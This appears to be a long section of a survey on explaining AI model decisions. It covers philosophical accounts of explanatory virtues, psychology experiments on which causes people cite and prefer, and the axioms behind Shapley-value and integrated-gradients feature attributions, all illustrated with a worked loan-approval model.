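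Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Only Ptolemy's system was consistent with the accepted explanations of falling stones and water pumps, which required a stationary Earth. Copernicus's system was simpler in that it explained the broad features of planetary motion with one circle per planet instead of two, but calculating a planet's position took as much work in either system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use this case to illustrate simplicity, but they credit Copernicus with Kepler's ellipses, which makes the choice between the systems look easier than it was.

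Samir Okasha applied Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining voters' rankings, to theory choice. He reached the more drastic conclusion that if each criterion ranks the theories, no method that meets certain reasonable conditions can combine the rankings into one. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* describes this argument and responds to it by drawing on the subjective element that Kuhn allowed. Another way to avoid Okasha's conclusion is to replace the rankings with numbers on a common scale, which can be added up.

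### The Bayesian version

Probability provides such a scale. By Bayes' rule, an explanation's probability given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the evidence. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that the virtues people care about are terms in this sum, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt their scheme. Below, p(x) is the probability that an explanation gives to all the observations together, and p(xᵢ) is the probability it gives to one of them.

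| Virtue | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p(x) | how well the explanation predicts the observations as a whole |
| Descriptiveness | Σ log p(xᵢ) | how well it predicts each observation separately |
| Co-explanation | log [p(x) / Π p(xᵢ)] | how much better it predicts the pattern than the separate observations would suggest |
| Precision | expected value of log p(x) if the explanation is true | how definite its predictions are |

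The logarithm of accuracy is the sum of descriptiveness and co-explanation. Precision divides the same way into power (expected descriptiveness) and unification (expected co-explanation). The prior accounts for simplicity.

Suppose the loan model approves two applicants with identical files. Three explanations of its behaviour get these scores, in bits:

| Explanation | Descriptiveness | Co-explanation | Log of accuracy | Precision |
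|---|---|---|---|---|
| It tosses a coin for each file | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| It treats identical files alike, with even odds of approval | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| It approves all such files | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin and the even-odds explanation both give each approval a probability of one half, but only the even-odds explanation links the approvals. An explanation that the model refuses all such files would be as precise as the last one in the table, but wrong, so precision is valuable only when the explanation is also accurate. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that precision can be a vice when the world is hard to predict.

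An explanation that predicts every decision with certainty scores zero for co-explanation, because it leaves no uncertainty for a pattern to reduce. The eight-row loan table and a one-sentence rule that reproduces it therefore get the same scores on all four measures, although most people would say that only the rule unifies the decisions. For a model without randomness, evaluators have to use simplicity to choose between such explanations.

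The two papers also differ over precision. Wojtowicz and DeDeo average over the data that the explanation predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision in the same way, but their formula averages over possible data without tying them to the explanation. If the average covers what the model does, the formula measures expected accuracy, and a definite but false explanation no longer scores well.

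### Three measures of simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation's parsimony (the number of entities in it), conciseness (its description length in bits) and complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates it). Suppose an explanation lists a cut-off score for each of 1,000 loan sizes, and every cut-off is the loan size divided by the same number. The explanation has 1,000 entities and takes thousands of bits to write out, but a one-line program can generate it.

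Each measure of simplicity has a weakness. Parsimony depends on what counts as one entity, and it treats an intricate entity the same as a trivial one. Description length depends on the encoding and on what the reader already knows. The shortest program depends on the programming language, and no algorithm can find it in every case. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, reports a more general doubt that simplicity may be a property of a hypothesis's wording and not of the hypothesis itself.

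The way simplicity is measured affects the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which redescribes a network's internal activity using a few features from a large dictionary. Counting active features encourages ever larger dictionaries of ever narrower features, since one narrow feature can then replace two broad ones. But picking one feature out of about a million takes 20 bits, the same as picking two in sequence out of about a thousand. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, using description length instead of a count helped prevent this unwanted splitting of features.

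Description length also measures simplicity and accuracy in the same unit, bits. Suppose one rule takes 20 bits and gets 10 of a model's 100 decisions wrong, while another takes 60 bits and gets 2 wrong. Recovering all 100 decisions also requires a list of the rule's errors. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 decisions out of 100, so listing the first rule's errors takes log₂ of that number, or about 44 bits. There are only 4,950 ways to choose 2, so listing the second rule's errors takes about 12 bits.

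| | 20-bit rule | 60-bit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in 100 decisions | 10 | 2 |
| Bits to list them | 44 | 12 |
| Total | 64 | 72 |
| Misses in 1,000 decisions | 100 | 20 |
| Bits to list them | 464 | 138 |
| Total | 484 | 198 |

The short rule scores better at 100 decisions, and the long rule scores much better at 1,000. With these error rates, the preference changes at about 125 decisions. The model and both rules are the same throughout, so the short rule's better score at 100 decisions is not evidence that the model is simple. It only shows that 100 decisions are too few for the long rule's greater accuracy to make up for its extra length.

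### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation should be hard to vary, and used the seasons as an example. In the Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable and false, since Australia has summer during the Greek winter. But even before anyone knew that, a storyteller could have changed the characters or their motives and kept the same predictions. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and each detail of it is needed to account for the seasons.

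Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a formula. They give each explanation E the value

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. They count E as hard to vary if this value is a local maximum, which means that no small edit to E, such as adding, deleting or replacing a few symbols, gives a higher one. If k is description length, and accuracy is the probability of picking out the right set of misses by chance, hv is minus the total in the table above. The short rule scores −64 at 100 decisions and the long one −72. Both could be hard to vary, since neither need be a small edit of the other.

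The rule "high income, unless there is an unrepaid missed payment" does well on this test. Without the exception, the rule would wrongly approve the applicant's brother. If the exception covered every missed payment, the rule would wrongly refuse the applicant. Adding "and brown eyes" would lengthen the rule without improving it.

The formula captures only part of Deutsch's idea. Replacing Demeter with another goddess doesn't change the myth's accuracy or length, so this swap counts against the myth only if the formula requires a strict maximum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want altered explanations to do worse on new data, but their formula includes only the data the explanation was fitted to.

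### Whether the virtues point to truth

In inference to the best explanation, people accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. Lipton notes that "best" could mean the most likely explanation or the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Lipton thinks scientists use loveliness as a guide to how likely an explanation is. Showing this would require identifying what makes an explanation lovely, and showing that scientists tend to judge lovelier explanations more likely and do so because they are lovelier. This would describe how scientists reason, but it would not show that they are right to reason that way. Lipton admits that it is unclear why "ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds", though he thinks any other method of induction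 would be equally hard to justify.

The case for each virtue is different. Internal consistency has the strongest link to truth, because a contradiction can't be true. If a bank tells the applicant that her income was enough whatever else was on her file, and also that it would have refused her without the repayment, we know without running the model that at least one of the statements is false. But an explanation can be consistent and still be false.

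Before testing, broader scope counts against an explanation. "The model approves everyone with a high income" can't be more probable than "the model approves everyone with a high income and a repayment", because the first claim implies the second. But a broader claim can be wrong in more ways, so it gains more support if it survives testing.

Simplicity is the most disputed virtue. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, follows Bas van Fraassen in classing it as pragmatic, meaning that it is a reason to use a theory whether or not the theory is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that all the virtues they list are signs of truth, but refer readers to a book by Samuel Schindler for a detailed defence. Lange (2020) denies that any virtue always improves an explanation, because what we should expect of an explanation depends on what we already know about the facts. This seems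 the most useful view for AI, since we have good reason to expect a short explanation of a model we know to be a decision tree with five branches, but not of a network with billions of parameters.

Another objection is that probabilities can't capture explanation at all. *The Logic of Explanatory Power* (Schupbach and Sprenger, 2010) proposed a measure of how much less surprising a hypothesis h makes the evidence e: [P(h|e) − P(h|¬e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|¬e)]. In 2015 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that this and similar measures fail on standard examples of explanation. Newton's theory still explains the orbits of the planets even though physicists know it is false, but because its probability is zero, the measures give it either a perverse score or none. They can also miss a real cause if a third factor affects both the cause and its effect in a way that offsets the correlation between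 them.

Glass, in *Coherence, Explanation, and Hypothesis Selection*, defends another measure, P(h and e) / P(h or e). On Newton, he replies that inference to the best explanation compares only theories that might still be true. For the hidden cause, he gives an example in which the effect has a probability of 0.62 whether or not the cause occurs, so Schupbach and Sprenger's measure is zero. Glass's measure is 0.439 for the cause and 0.321 for its absence, which he considers satisfactory. But the scores differ only because the cause is present more often than it is absent, and two unrelated events with the same frequencies would get the same scores. Intervening would reveal the connection, because on Glass's figures the effect would have a probability of 0.44 if the cause were prevented and 0.69 if it were produced.

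*Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power* (Roche and Sober, 2022) extends the criticism to every existing measure that uses probabilities alone. The measures have been more successful as tools for finding true hypotheses. In Glass's earlier simulations, picking the hypothesis with the highest score found the true one almost as often as picking the most probable one, and more often when the prior probabilities were uncertain enough. Glass accepts Glymour's point that this advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows, and offers a new measure to address this problem.

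Philosophers also disagree about whether these are virtues of explanations in particular or of hypotheses in general. Cabrera, in *Does IBE Require a 'Model' of Explanation?*, notes that rival accounts of explanation support different inferences. Hempel's requires a law, so it would exclude Darwin's conclusion that all organisms share an ancestor. A causal account allows that conclusion but can't easily cover the explanation of one law by a deeper one. Accepting every account leads to conflict, because the best causal explanation of some results in quantum physics may contradict the best unifying one. Cabrera would therefore drop the requirement that a hypothesis fit an account of explanation. He argues that once we know how virtuous a hypothesis is, learning that it also fits the correct account shouldn't change its probability. Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific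 Inquiry*, takes nearly the opposite view, that finding explanations is a separate goal and that looking for simplicity or unifying power can't replace it. The examples of the brown-eyed borrowers and the hidden cause support Woodward, at least where the explanation is meant to identify causes.

### Explaining a model that can be rerun

Scientists often rely on the virtues because they can't make the observation that would settle the matter. The auditor can make it by running the loan model on a file with a high income and an unrepaid missed payment. The result is a score of 0.3 and a refusal, so the simpler of the auditor's two explanations is false. Lipton's favourite example also involves a test. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that childbed fever struck mostly in one of his hospital's two maternity wards, and suspected that medical students were bringing infection there from autopsies.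 He had them disinfect their hands, and the fever declined. Semmelweis worked out what to test by looking for a good explanation, but most of his evidence came from the test. Testing a model takes much less effort than testing a change in hospital practice.

But researchers who can rerun a model still have to choose between rival explanations. A real model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so some explanations will agree on every input tested. Others agree on every possible input. For example, "high income, unless there is an unrepaid missed payment" and "high income with either a repayment or no missed payment" give the same decisions in all eight rows, but a network could compute them by different steps. To choose between explanations of those steps, researchers have to examine and alter the network's internal parts.

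The argument that simplicity is evidence of truth weakens when the whole model is open to inspection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the complete record of a network's calculations for one input, which they call the "straightforward explanation". It is accurate, precise and true, but they don't count it as a good explanation, chiefly because it isn't simple. Here simplicity makes an explanation usable, but it can't be a clue to a hidden truth because the calculations are already known. Simplicity still has some value as evidence when people want to predict decisions the model hasn't yet made, because a list of past exceptions doesn't help with new cases.

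Fruitfulness applies almost unchanged, and means that an explanation succeeds on inputs that were not used to form it. Consistency with accepted beliefs needs more care, because an explanation of the loan model should agree with everything else known about that model, but not necessarily with what people know about lending. Otherwise the criterion would count against the true statement that a repaid missed payment raised the applicant's score. Zukerman asks that explanations fit shared beliefs, such as the belief that obesity raises the risk of a heart attack, but she allows them to report that a model contradicts such beliefs.

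She also sets aside two virtues that seem worth keeping, causal adequacy and refutability. She considers causal adequacy irrelevant because an explanation doesn't cause the model's output. But a theory of gravity doesn't move the planets either, and it is causally adequate if the causes it cites do. She thinks refutability doesn't apply to the explanation of a single outcome, but running the model once without the applicant's repayment could refute the claim that it would then have refused the applicant.

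Scope matters less when someone wants to understand a single decision, though it can still add useful information. Zukerman gives the example of explaining that a model rated a car acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot, and adding that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to appeal to laws that hold for neural networks in general. But a bank applicant can learn what would have changed the decision from a regularity that holds for every input to that bank's model, even if another bank's model works differently.

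## Experiments on which causes people cite and prefer

People usually explain a forest fire by the lightning and not by the oxygen. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, call the ability to make this choice "causal selection" and distinguish it from working out which factors had any influence at all. Someone who knows exactly how the fire started can rule out the colour of the trees, but still has to choose between the lightning and the oxygen.

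Lipton's foils only narrow the choice of causes. If the loan applicant asks why the bank approved her rather than refusing her, her income and her repayment both remain as answers. Psychologists have studied which of the remaining causes people cite and prefer.

### Unusual events and broken rules

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people treat whatever is normal in a situation as background and cite what departs from it. In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski developed this idea into the abnormal conditions focus model, in which people compare an event with the normal course of things and cite a condition that was both necessary for the event and abnormal. Under this model, people would not cite oxygen as the cause of a fire, because it is necessary but always present. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*,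 reverse the example. If people struck matches all the time, but fires started only on the rare occasions when oxygen was present, oxygen would seem to be the cause.

An event can also be abnormal because it breaks a rule. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested such a case in 2008 with a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem, although the assistant had also taken a pen.

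In a later version of the story, professors were allowed to take pens, and participants were much less inclined to call Professor Smith the cause of the problem. Another version tested which of the two kinds of abnormality mattered more. Professors always took pens despite the rule, and assistants never did despite being allowed to. Participants still tended to say that the professor, not the assistant, had caused the problem, so the broken rule counted for more than rarity in that case.

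Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe explained such results by the alternatives that people consider. People more naturally imagine the professor obeying the rule and leaving the pens alone, which would have prevented the problem, than the assistant giving up something she was entitled to do. A rival explanation is that people blame rule-breakers and say "caused" when they mean "is to blame for". Both explanations fit the pen study, so researchers needed a different kind of story to test one against the other.

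### When either cause is enough

Icard and colleagues wrote stories in which Billy and Suzy each do something that contributes to an outcome. In one, they walk into a room with a motion detector. Some participants read that the detector goes off only if two people are in the room, and others read that one person is enough. Suzy was always supposed to be there, but in half the versions Billy was not supposed to be. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused the detector to go off. A second experiment used improbable events instead of broken rules. After exclusions, the two experiments had 426 and 370 participants.

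| | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cause follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Cause breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Cause is probable | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Cause is improbable | 5.58 | 3.89 |

Abnormality raised the ratings when both causes were needed and lowered them when either was enough. Blame can't easily explain this reversal, because Billy broke the same rule whichever way the detector worked. Blame may still play some part, since the effect of breaking a rule was smaller in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

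A cause's rating can also depend on how normal the other cause is. In an earlier study, a player won a game if a coin landed heads and two dice totalled more than a set threshold. The coin landed heads and he rolled a 12. People gave the coin less credit when the threshold was 11 than when it was 2, though the coin was equally likely to land heads either way. The difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice alone would have been enough to win.

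### Imagining how things might have gone

Icard and colleagues account for all these results with one procedure. To judge how far a cause C produced an outcome, a person imagines the situation many times over:

1. In each imagined version, C either happens or doesn't. The more normal C is, the more often it happens.
2. If C doesn't happen, the person leaves the other cause as it actually was and checks whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether C was necessary.
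3. If C happens, the person lets the other cause vary too and checks whether the outcome still follows. This tests whether C was sufficient.
4. The strength of C is the proportion of checks that succeed.

If p is how normal C is, on a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of C is (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency. When both causes are needed, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is a, the normality of the other cause, so the strength is 1 − p + pa. When either cause is enough and both happened, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p. Suppose a is 0.5 and C becomes less normal, with p falling from 0.9 to 0.1. The strength of C rises from 0.55 to 0.95 if both causes are needed, but falls from 0.9 to 0.1 if either is enough.

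The formula also implies that breaking a rule should raise a person's rating more when the other person breaks one too. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the strength rises by only 0.08 when a is 0.9, but by 0.72 when a is 0.1. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* tested this with 1,008 participants and found the effect. None of these experiments shows that people actually run through imagined cases. Icard and colleagues say only that the ratings are compatible with it.

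Quillien and Lucas changed the procedure so that people imagine alternatives close to what happened, then judge C by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. In each alternative, an event keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise varies according to its usual frequency. The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73.

The two theories make much the same predictions for two causes, so Quillien and Lucas designed games with more causes. In one game, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins if at least three are coloured. Two of the urns have one coloured ball in ten, and the other two have nine in ten. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. The formula of Icard and colleagues therefore predicts more credit for the probable draws. But 37 participants rated the improbable draws higher,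 averaging 6.45 against 5.35 on a nine-point scale, as the correlation theory predicts.

In another game, the player drew from three urns, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95%, and needed two coloured balls to win. When he drew three, people gave the most credit to the 50% urn (6.52), followed by the 5% urn (5.52) and the 95% urn (5.12). Rarity alone can't explain this ranking. In many imagined rounds, the 5% urn fails and the 95% urn succeeds, so the 50% urn decides the game. When the player failed at the 95% urn and won with the other two, people gave more credit to the 5% urn (7.65) than to the 50% urn (6.36). The odds were the same in both cases, so people must have considered what actually happened.

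### Preferring fewer causes

In all these experiments, every cause presented had contributed to the outcome, and people only had to say how much each one mattered. By contrast, experiments on simplicity usually ask people to choose between rival explanations, at least one of which may be false.

Many of these experiments build on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which judges hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence and each other. Zukerman lists consistency, priority for observed data and analogy with accepted explanations among its principles. The theory also favours explanations that make fewer assumptions. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested this preference in 1993 with a scenario about a woman called Cheryl, who is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Pregnancy would explain all three symptoms. Alternatively, each could have a separate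 cause: she might have mononucleosis, have stopped exercising and have a virus. People rated pregnancy as the better and more probable explanation.

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that these people may have been responding to probability alone. If the four conditions are about equally common, a person is much less likely to have three of them than one. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked for the probability of each condition, and when multiplied, the answers gave the three-part explanation a lower probability in every case they used.

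Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases on a planet of 750 aliens. One alien, Treda, has two symptoms, which could come from a single disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Lombrozo then told 144 students how many aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers between groups. At one extreme, 50 aliens had the single disease, 610 had one of the other two, and 620 had the other. If the diseases are independent, about 504 aliens would have both of the other two, which makes the pair ten times as probable as the single disease. Even so, 39% of this group chose the single disease.

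Across the groups, people behaved as if they used the frequencies correctly but started out believing that the simpler explanation was about four times as probable as the alternative (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). Most knew how to combine the probabilities, since 69% solved a problem that required it. When a new group was told how many aliens had each pair of diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of people who had to work out those numbers from the same frequencies.

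Choosing the single disease may also have distorted people's memory of the evidence. In another experiment, participants saw pictures of individual aliens and later estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, the single disease's true frequency was about 7%. People who still chose the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated it at 8%.

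Researchers disagree about why people prefer simple explanations. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found that people's estimates of how probable the explanations were before considering the symptoms favoured the complex one, because people made arithmetic mistakes. A bias towards simplicity sometimes appeared once people considered the symptoms, but it vanished when the complex explanation was easier to take in, or after practice with similar cases. If this is right, people prefer explanations that are easy to process, and the number of causes is a poor measure of how easy they are. Jones, in *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, describes seven experiments by Ori Friedman and others which suggest instead that people generally like reaching goals efficiently.

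In experiments with 1,312 people, *The Allure of Simplicity* found that merely labelling an explanation "simplest" could bias choices beyond what the probabilities justified. People resisted the label better when the explanations were familiar and less mathematical. This is a reason to be cautious about AI tools that advertise their explanations as simple, since few users know the subject well.

### Preferring more causes

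Lim and Oppenheimer contrast Lombrozo's results with those of Zemla and others, who found that people prefer complex explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains, and they report four studies that support this.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, explain both preferences by proposing that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable before the evidence is considered, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. Suppose a plane crashes, and each kind of mechanical failure has a one in 1,000 chance. A landing-system failure is then 1,000 times as probable as independent failures of the wings and the engine. But suppose witnesses also saw black smoke coming from the engine. If a landing-system failure would produce both the crash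 and the smoke only once in 10,000 cases, while the double failure always would, the double failure becomes ten times as probable as the landing-system failure.

In Lombrozo's experiments the diseases always caused their symptoms, so the simpler and the more complex explanation both fitted the evidence perfectly. Johnson and colleagues found that people preferred simplicity less when causes only sometimes produced their effects, and less when explaining social events than physical ones. The signs people use to judge explanations can mislead them. In earlier work on drawing curves through data points, people thought that more complex curves passed closer to the points even when the fit was the same.

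The preference for fewer causes also depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared three arrangements, with 544 participants. People strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects, as in the alien studies. They modestly preferred one cause when there was a single effect that the two causes produced jointly, and they preferred two causes in the third arrangement. It is also uncertain which causes people count. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes the total number of causes from the number left unexplained, and people seem to care more about the second. "Your income fell because you lost your job when the factory closed" mentions several causes, but only the closure is left unexplained.

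These results show which explanations satisfy people, but a satisfying explanation may not be true. Lombrozo's students often found one explanation more satisfying than another even when the figures they were given made it much less likely to be correct. Similarly, an applicant might prefer "you have a high income" to "you have a high income and repaid your missed payment", even though the model would have rejected her application without the repayment.

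It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to AI. Most participants were students or online workers reading about invented people, aliens and games. Miller cites Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the same kinds of explanation that people give for human behaviour. That argument makes the pen study relevant to a robot or a chatbot, but perhaps less so to a credit score.

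### Whether abnormal causes are the useful ones

The preference for abnormal causes may be useful, because such causes are often the ones to change. If professors stopped taking the pens, the receptionist would have one when she needed it. Stopping the assistants would also work, but it would defeat the purpose of putting out the pens. Quillien and Lucas make the related argument that selecting causes helps people find the ones that would produce the same outcome in other circumstances. Oxygen is a poor choice by this standard because it is usually present without a fire.

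But an abnormal cause may be impossible to change. Nobody can prevent lightning, so foresters clear away dry wood, which is normal in a forest. An applicant may be unable to raise her unusually low income. Abnormality is a rough guide to what people can change, so if an explanation is meant as advice, it seems better to select causes that people can change. The experiments above also measured how people rated causes, but did not test whether people who heard the abnormal cause went on to solve the problem.

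### Selecting features by size or by abnormality

An AI model may use hundreds of features, so explanation tools usually calculate an attribution for each one and show the user only the k largest, where k is a small number such as three or five. This method, called top-k selection, makes an explanation sparse, but whether a feature is rare or breaks a rule doesn't affect the selection unless the attribution method happens to reflect it.

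The two ways of selecting can disagree on the loan model. Suppose two lenders use the model, and both lend only to people with a missed payment on record. The model then approves applicants exactly when they have both a high income and a repayment. The applicant's attributions depend only on the model and her file, so at both lenders they are 0.4 for income, 0.1 for the missed payment and 0.6 for the repayment. Top-1 selection therefore cites the repayment at both lenders.

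Now suppose that high incomes are common and repayments rare at the first lender, and the other way round at the second. If income and repayment are independent, and how normal a feature is equals its frequency, the formula from Icard and colleagues gives these strengths:

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a high income | 80% | 10% |
| Applicants with a repayment | 10% | 80% |
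| Strength of income | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Strength of repayment | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Feature cited by abnormality | repayment | income |
| Feature cited by top-1 | repayment | repayment |

The correlation measure that Quillien and Lucas use leads to the same choices. With s at 0.73, it is 0.90 for the rare feature and 0.38 for the common one.

Both answers for the second lender are true of the model, but they answer different questions. The typical applicant there has repaid but has a low income, so the model gives her 0.5 and refuses her. Our applicant's income explains why she did better than the typical applicant, while her repayment is the feature whose absence would have lowered her score the most. Selecting causes by abnormality therefore works like choosing the typical applicant as a foil, and it is the better rule when someone wants to know what was special about a case.

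A tool that selects causes by rarity can give different answers depending on whose data it uses. A high income may be rare among a lender's applicants but common in the city. Selecting by rarity can also miss broken rules. If the applicant's brother asks why he was refused, people would probably point to his missed payment, because borrowers are supposed to pay on time. But everyone at these lenders has missed a payment, so the tool would pass over it. Top-1 selection does better here and cites the missed payment, because hiding it raises his score by 0.5, while hiding his income lowers the score by only 0.2. However, a method that only hides what is in his file can't cite something missing from it, such as his failure to repay, even though a repayment would raise his score from 0.3 to 0.9.

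Always citing the rarest feature would not match the experiments either. Suppose another model approves anyone who has either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. If guarantors are rare, the results from Icard and colleagues suggest that people would give more credit to the savings, because either feature alone was enough. Hiding one feature at a time would not reproduce this preference, because the decision stays the same each time and both features score zero. To select causes as people do, a tool would need to account for how the features combine as well as how common they are.

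Readers of any short list must also decide what its omissions mean. *Inside Ockham's Razor* distinguishes "agnostic" explanations, which leave open whether the omitted causes were present, from "atheist" ones, which rule them out. A tool that shows only the top feature is agnostic about the rest. But an applicant who reads "approved because you repaid your missed payment" may conclude that her income made no difference, and reapply after taking a lower-paid job.

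## What has been proved about feature attributions

Top-k selection depends on the attributions it ranks, and different methods give different attributions for the same file. One way to choose between methods, called the axiomatic approach, is to state properties (axioms) that any acceptable attribution must have and prove which methods have them. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the result is a theorem about the method, so it doesn't depend on a particular dataset or network.

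### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a cost or gain among the members of a group. To apply it to a model, one treats the features as the members and the score as the gain. The rule adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it makes. For feature i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

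where n is the number of features and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

For the loan applicant, adding her income to an empty file raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.4. Income comes first in two of the six orders, so this contribution has a weight of 1/3. Adding her income to a file that already has the missed payment raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a contribution of only 0.2. That happens in one order, so the weight is 1/6. These are the contributions in all six orders:

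| Order of adding | Income (A) | Missed payment (B) | Repayment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.367 | −0.133 | 0.267 |

The averages add up to 0.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the empty file's score of 0.4. Income now ranks above repayment, whereas hiding one feature at a time put repayment first. The missed payment gets a negative number even though deleting it from her file would lower her score by 0.1. This is because adding the missed payment before the repayment lowers the score, which happens in three of the orders, and these drops outweigh its effects in the other orders.

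### The axioms of SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is the best-known use of Shapley values to explain models. They justified it with three axioms:

1. Local accuracy: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a base value.
2. Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
3. Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution doesn't fall.

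This "consistency" only limits how a feature's credit may change when the model changes. It is different from getting the same explanation on a repeated run or from a second model that works the same way. Hiding one feature at a time satisfies missingness and consistency but fails local accuracy, because the applicant's three numbers add up to 1.1.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that only Shapley values satisfy all three axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that a method that always adds the features in the same order also satisfies them. If a model's output is the product of three yes-or-no features, this method gives all the credit to the last feature. Excluding such methods requires a fourth axiom, symmetry, which gives equal credit to features that the model treats alike and that have equal values.

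Integrated gradients, another method from 2017, is for models whose output changes smoothly with the input. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also starts from axioms. Completeness is the same as local accuracy. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for a feature that changes the prediction, though some papers use the word for the converse rule that a feature with no effect gets zero. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two models that give the same output for every input.

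Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP that works through a network layer by layer, violates implementation invariance because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and Najmi apply it to the product of three features, each equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network starts by multiplying the first two features, they get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. If it starts with the last two, they get 1/4 each and the first gets 1/2. This is a defect if the goal is to explain how the output depends on the input. But an explanation of the network's internal steps should differ between the two networks, so it should not be required to satisfy implementation invariance.

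### Many ways to remove a feature

Shapley's formula needs a score for every set of features, but a real model usually can't run with features missing. Something has to replace them, and the axioms don't determine what. Suppose a bank's records contain equal numbers of the six kinds of file that can occur without a clerical error. Four ways of removing features give the applicant these Shapley values:

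| Replacement for removed features | Income | Missed payment | Repayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from an empty file | 0.367 | −0.133 | 0.267 | 0.5 |
| Values from a file with only a high income | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Values from each recorded file in turn, averaged | 0.178 | −0.056 | 0.278 | 0.4 |
| Average score of recorded files that share the remaining features | 0.181 | −0.028 | 0.247 | 0.4 |

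Each row satisfies local accuracy for its own base value, but income ranks first only in the row for the empty file. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, because of such differences, the uniqueness of the Shapley value is no reason to trust any one version.

The last method in the table, which uses conditional averages, can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the model used only three. The method still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores applicants' sex could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Replacing values with ones from recorded files avoids this mistake, but it relies on the model's scores for impossible files, such as one with a repayment and no missed payment.

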